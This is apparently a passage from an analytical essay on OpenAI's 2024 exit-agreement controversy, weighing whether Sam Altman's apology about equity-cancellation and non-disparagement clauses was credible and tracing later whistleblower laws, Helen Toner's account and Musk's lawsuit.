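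The release let people report to government agencies, but they had to give up any money that resulted. That waiver was also risky for OpenAI, because in September 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had penalised the private company Monolith Resources for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards.

These laws did little for someone who thought their employer was taking a dangerous but legal risk. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Kokotajlo helped to organise. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks.

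California partly closed this gap with SB 53, an advanced AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most powerful models from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who noticed the same danger might not qualify. The broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also have covered former employees and voided any agreement to waive its protections.

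Both measures protect reports to officials or to people inside the company, so neither would have given Leike a right to post his criticisms on X.

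## Whether Altman's apology was credible

Altman apologised on X on Saturday 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He claimed that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. He claimed that he had not known about the provision threatening to take back equity, and that staff had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month. He accepted the blame ("this is on me") and invited worried former employees to contact him.

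Altman had good reason to apologize quickly. Many OpenAI employees got most of their expected pay in equity, and a share sale in February had valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Current staff would face the same exit papers when they left, and Vox's sources said its report had caused a firestorm inside the company. The speed of the apology is therefore weak evidence of what Altman had known.

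### The threads between 18 and 28 May

Hacker News users discussed the apology on 18 May, the case for the old board on 21 May and the leaked documents on 22 May. A second post about the documents, "Leaked OpenAI Docs Show Sam Altman Clearly Aware of Silencing Former Employees", reached the top ten on 28 May, according to Hacker News Recap's *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals what led to Sam Altman's brief ousting* (2024).

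The titles got harsher over those ten days, but that doesn't show that commenters changed their minds. To show that, someone would have to find users who defended Altman on 18 May and criticised him on 22 May, and titles and rankings don't identify them. The order of the threads is a little more informative, because "The OpenAI board was right" appeared a day before the leak, so at least one user had sided with the directors without seeing the documents.

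In a Hacker News discussion of Altman's firing, one user called him "a world-class manipulator" but also thought the directors who fired him had "panicked, and folded". Another replied that they should have explained their position to the public, or at least to the employees, because a good reason might have given them some credibility.

The dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice may also have affected the mood. On 20 May, she alleged that OpenAI had used a voice "eerily similar" to hers after she rejected Altman's offer to take part. Altman replied that the voice came from another actor and was "never intended to resemble" Johansson's, and apologised to her for poor communication. At a staff meeting on 22 May, Murati went through the timeline of how OpenAI had hired the voice actors. A later report that OpenAI had not copied Johansson's voice supported Altman's account. The dispute gave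 people another reason to ask whether his public statements were reliable, but it was not evidence of what he knew about the exit agreements.

### Whether OpenAI took equity back

Vox had hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reported no case in which OpenAI had cancelled a former employee's vested units, so Altman's first claim is probably true. But OpenAI had certainly threatened to cancel them. The representative who warned an employee about the effect on their equity added that this was "true for everyone". Most of the former employees gave in, so OpenAI had little need to carry out the threat.

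Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. But he also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which was not how the contracts worked.

Even Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had not yet tested the claim. He left in April 2024, and leavers had 60 days to sign, so his deadline cannot have passed by 18 May. His units were not yet due for cancellation under OpenAI's own rules, so the company could truthfully say it had not cancelled them.

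Altman's promise about the future was narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI also controlled who could take part in share sales. The company could have kept the promise and still left a critic unable to sell their units.

### What the signatures show

Altman's claim of ignorance suffered most from the leak, because the papers carried the names of four senior people.

| Document | Signed by | Relevant terms |
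|---|---|---|
| Agreement for Aestas, the company that held staff equity (10 April 2023) | Sam Altman | Leavers lose their units unless they sign a release within 60 days; the company decides who can sell |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leavers with vested units must sign a release within 60 days to keep them |
| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Leavers keep their vested units in return for promises that include secrecy and non-disparagement |

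Piper found Altman's signature three times on the final page of the Aestas agreement, which shows that he approved it but doesn't prove that he read it. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Still, this agreement governed the equity of his whole staff. If he signed it without learning its main conditions, he was careless about something that mattered a great deal to them, and he more or less conceded this when he wrote that he should have known.

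If Altman instead read every page, he would have known that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units. He would not have learned that the release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, because the Aestas clause mentioned only legal claims and the promise was in the document Lightcap signed.

The apology's credibility therefore depends heavily on what Altman meant by "this" in "i did not know this was happening". If he meant that staff were using the equity clause to silence people, his signature does not contradict him. If he meant the clause itself, which was in a document he had signed 13 months earlier, his claim can be true only if he had not read it, had not understood it or had forgotten it. The second meaning fits the post better, since he had just been writing about the clause. The most misleading part of the apology, whether or not he intended it,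 was his omission of the Aestas agreement. He mentioned the clause only as part of "our previous exit docs", but in the Aestas agreement it was also part of the terms on which staff held their equity.

Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is a fair suspicion. The phrase "clearly aware" in the Hacker News title of 28 May goes too far. It would be harder still to show that he *intended* to silence critics. An email in which he asked for the clause, or approved a threat to a particular person, would be good evidence, but Vox reported nothing of the kind and could not establish who had authorised the threat to exclude a former employee from share sales.

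### Kwon's account and the fix

Kwon gave OpenAI's fullest explanation in a message to employees that also leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took the blame for the delay. By this account, OpenAI adopted a bad clause when it first gave out equity and kept reusing the paperwork, and executives had little reason to notice the clause because the company never cancelled anyone's units. This is plausible, since companies often copy old contracts without thinking about each term.

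The account is more believable for Altman than for Kwon. The separation letter stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence and had Kwon's name at the bottom. He may have approved a template without reading it closely, but that sentence is harder to miss than a clause deep in a long agreement. After one former employee hired a lawyer, the threat changed from cancelling equity to blocking sales, so someone at OpenAI had also thought about the company's legal position.

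Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, which did not answer the question. Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap also answered questions about the agreements at the staff meeting on 22 May, but it did not report what they said.

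Altman and Kwon both said the fix had begun around mid-April, but their agreement is weak evidence because both were defending the company. Vox quoted an email from that spring in which OpenAI still insisted on a signature within seven days, but the email may date from before the team noticed the problem. Kokotajlo left without signing in April, and his refusal may have prompted the team to look at the clause, though this is a guess.

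When Altman posted, OpenAI had not finished whatever work it had begun in April. In its statement the following week, the company apologised that "we're only changing this language now". Most likely, some staff had started to redraft the forms for future leavers, which would not have helped people who had already signed.

### The release of former staff

On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI sent former employees its memo saying it would not cancel their vested units. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from the ones they had signed. According to the CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, it also would not enforce their non-solicitation terms, which typically stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

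This was much better than the offer of 18 May, when Altman had asked worried former employees to contact him, because each would have had to identify themselves to the chief executive as a possible critic of the company. Now OpenAI was contacting them, and several confirmed publicly that they had received the message. On 24 May Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, posted that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement to avoid losing his vested equity, in a thread that Fortune (2024) reproduced. The secrecy clause would have made such a post dangerous a week earlier.

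OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements unless the promise was mutual, with the company also agreeing not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, but it gave no number for the rest. Senior people with their own lawyers were probably the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and they would also have known the most about how the leadership made decisions. If so, the exception kept some of the best-informed critics quiet. OpenAI could have protected those employees without the exception, by releasing them from their promise and still keeping its own.

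The message also left open whether critics could sell their units. Piper called the release "a huge step forward" but still wanted OpenAI to promise not to exclude critics from sales. OpenAI told Vox only that it did not expect its past practice to change. It could easily have made the promise if it did not intend to exclude anyone.

### Toner's account and the directors' evidence

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, gave her account of the firing on a podcast on 28 May. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented events at the company, "in some cases, outright lying to the board". According to Toner, the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he regularly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest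 in the company. The Hacker News thread on her account and the second post about the leaked documents were in the top ten on the same day.

Toner had left the board in November 2023 and did not claim to know what Altman had read before signing the Aestas agreement. Her account matters because his claim of ignorance rests on his word. Her story about the fund is the most relevant because, if she was right, Altman had already described his own position without mentioning a fact that would have changed how people understood it, much as he left the Aestas agreement out of his apology.

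The best evidence on Altman's side came from the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed his firing. *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, a forum post, quoted OpenAI's summary of the review. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a good criticism of the directors. But the review ended in March 2024, two months before the exit agreements became public, and its finding that the board did not have to fire him does not show that he was candid.

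More of the directors' case came out later. In November 2025 thezvi discussed a deposition in which Sutskever described a memo he had written accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The same blogger, writing as Zvi, had concluded in *OpenAI #12* that any responsible board would have removed Altman if a Wall Street Journal report was accurate. According to that post, much of the board's information came from Murati, so Toner, Sutskever and the newspaper may not be three independent sources. Together they still give a reasonable person cause to want more than Altman's word, but none of this evidence is about the exit agreements.

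### From the open letter to Musk's lawsuit

In an open letter published in June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies not to enforce promises against criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The second request would have covered exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI had not ruled out. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. But Platformer headlined its article on the letter with a question about what the whistleblowers were *not* saying. The letter is good evidence that some insiders did not think the May changes were enough, but it adds no evidence about what Altman knew.

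In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The leaked release gives the complaint some support because it made people give up any reward for such reports. Altman had apologised for a separate problem, so OpenAI could have kept all its promises about equity and criticism and still have broken the whistleblower rules with its earlier contracts.

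*The OpenAI Files* followed in June 2025. Two nonprofit watchdogs compiled it from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, and used it to call for changes in how OpenAI was run (Nolan, 2025). It made the record easier to search. But a compilation mostly repeats evidence that is already public, so its conclusions were not a second confirmation for a reader who had followed the story since May 2024.

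Not everyone who examined the record trusted Altman less afterward. When the reporter Ronan Farrow answered questions on Hacker News about an article that had taken 18 months, one reader told him the article "made me like Sam Altman a lot more".

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the question of Altman's honesty but was decided on other grounds. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken their promise to keep it a nonprofit. Hours of testimony in the three-week trial concerned Altman's integrity, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. On 18 May 2026, exactly two years after the apology, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle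 with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The Hacker News Recap episode *Elon Musk has lost his lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2026) opened with that day's verdict. OpenAI clearly won, but the jurors never decided whether its founders had broken their promises to Musk. They also did not rule on the exit agreements, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines what Altman said about them.
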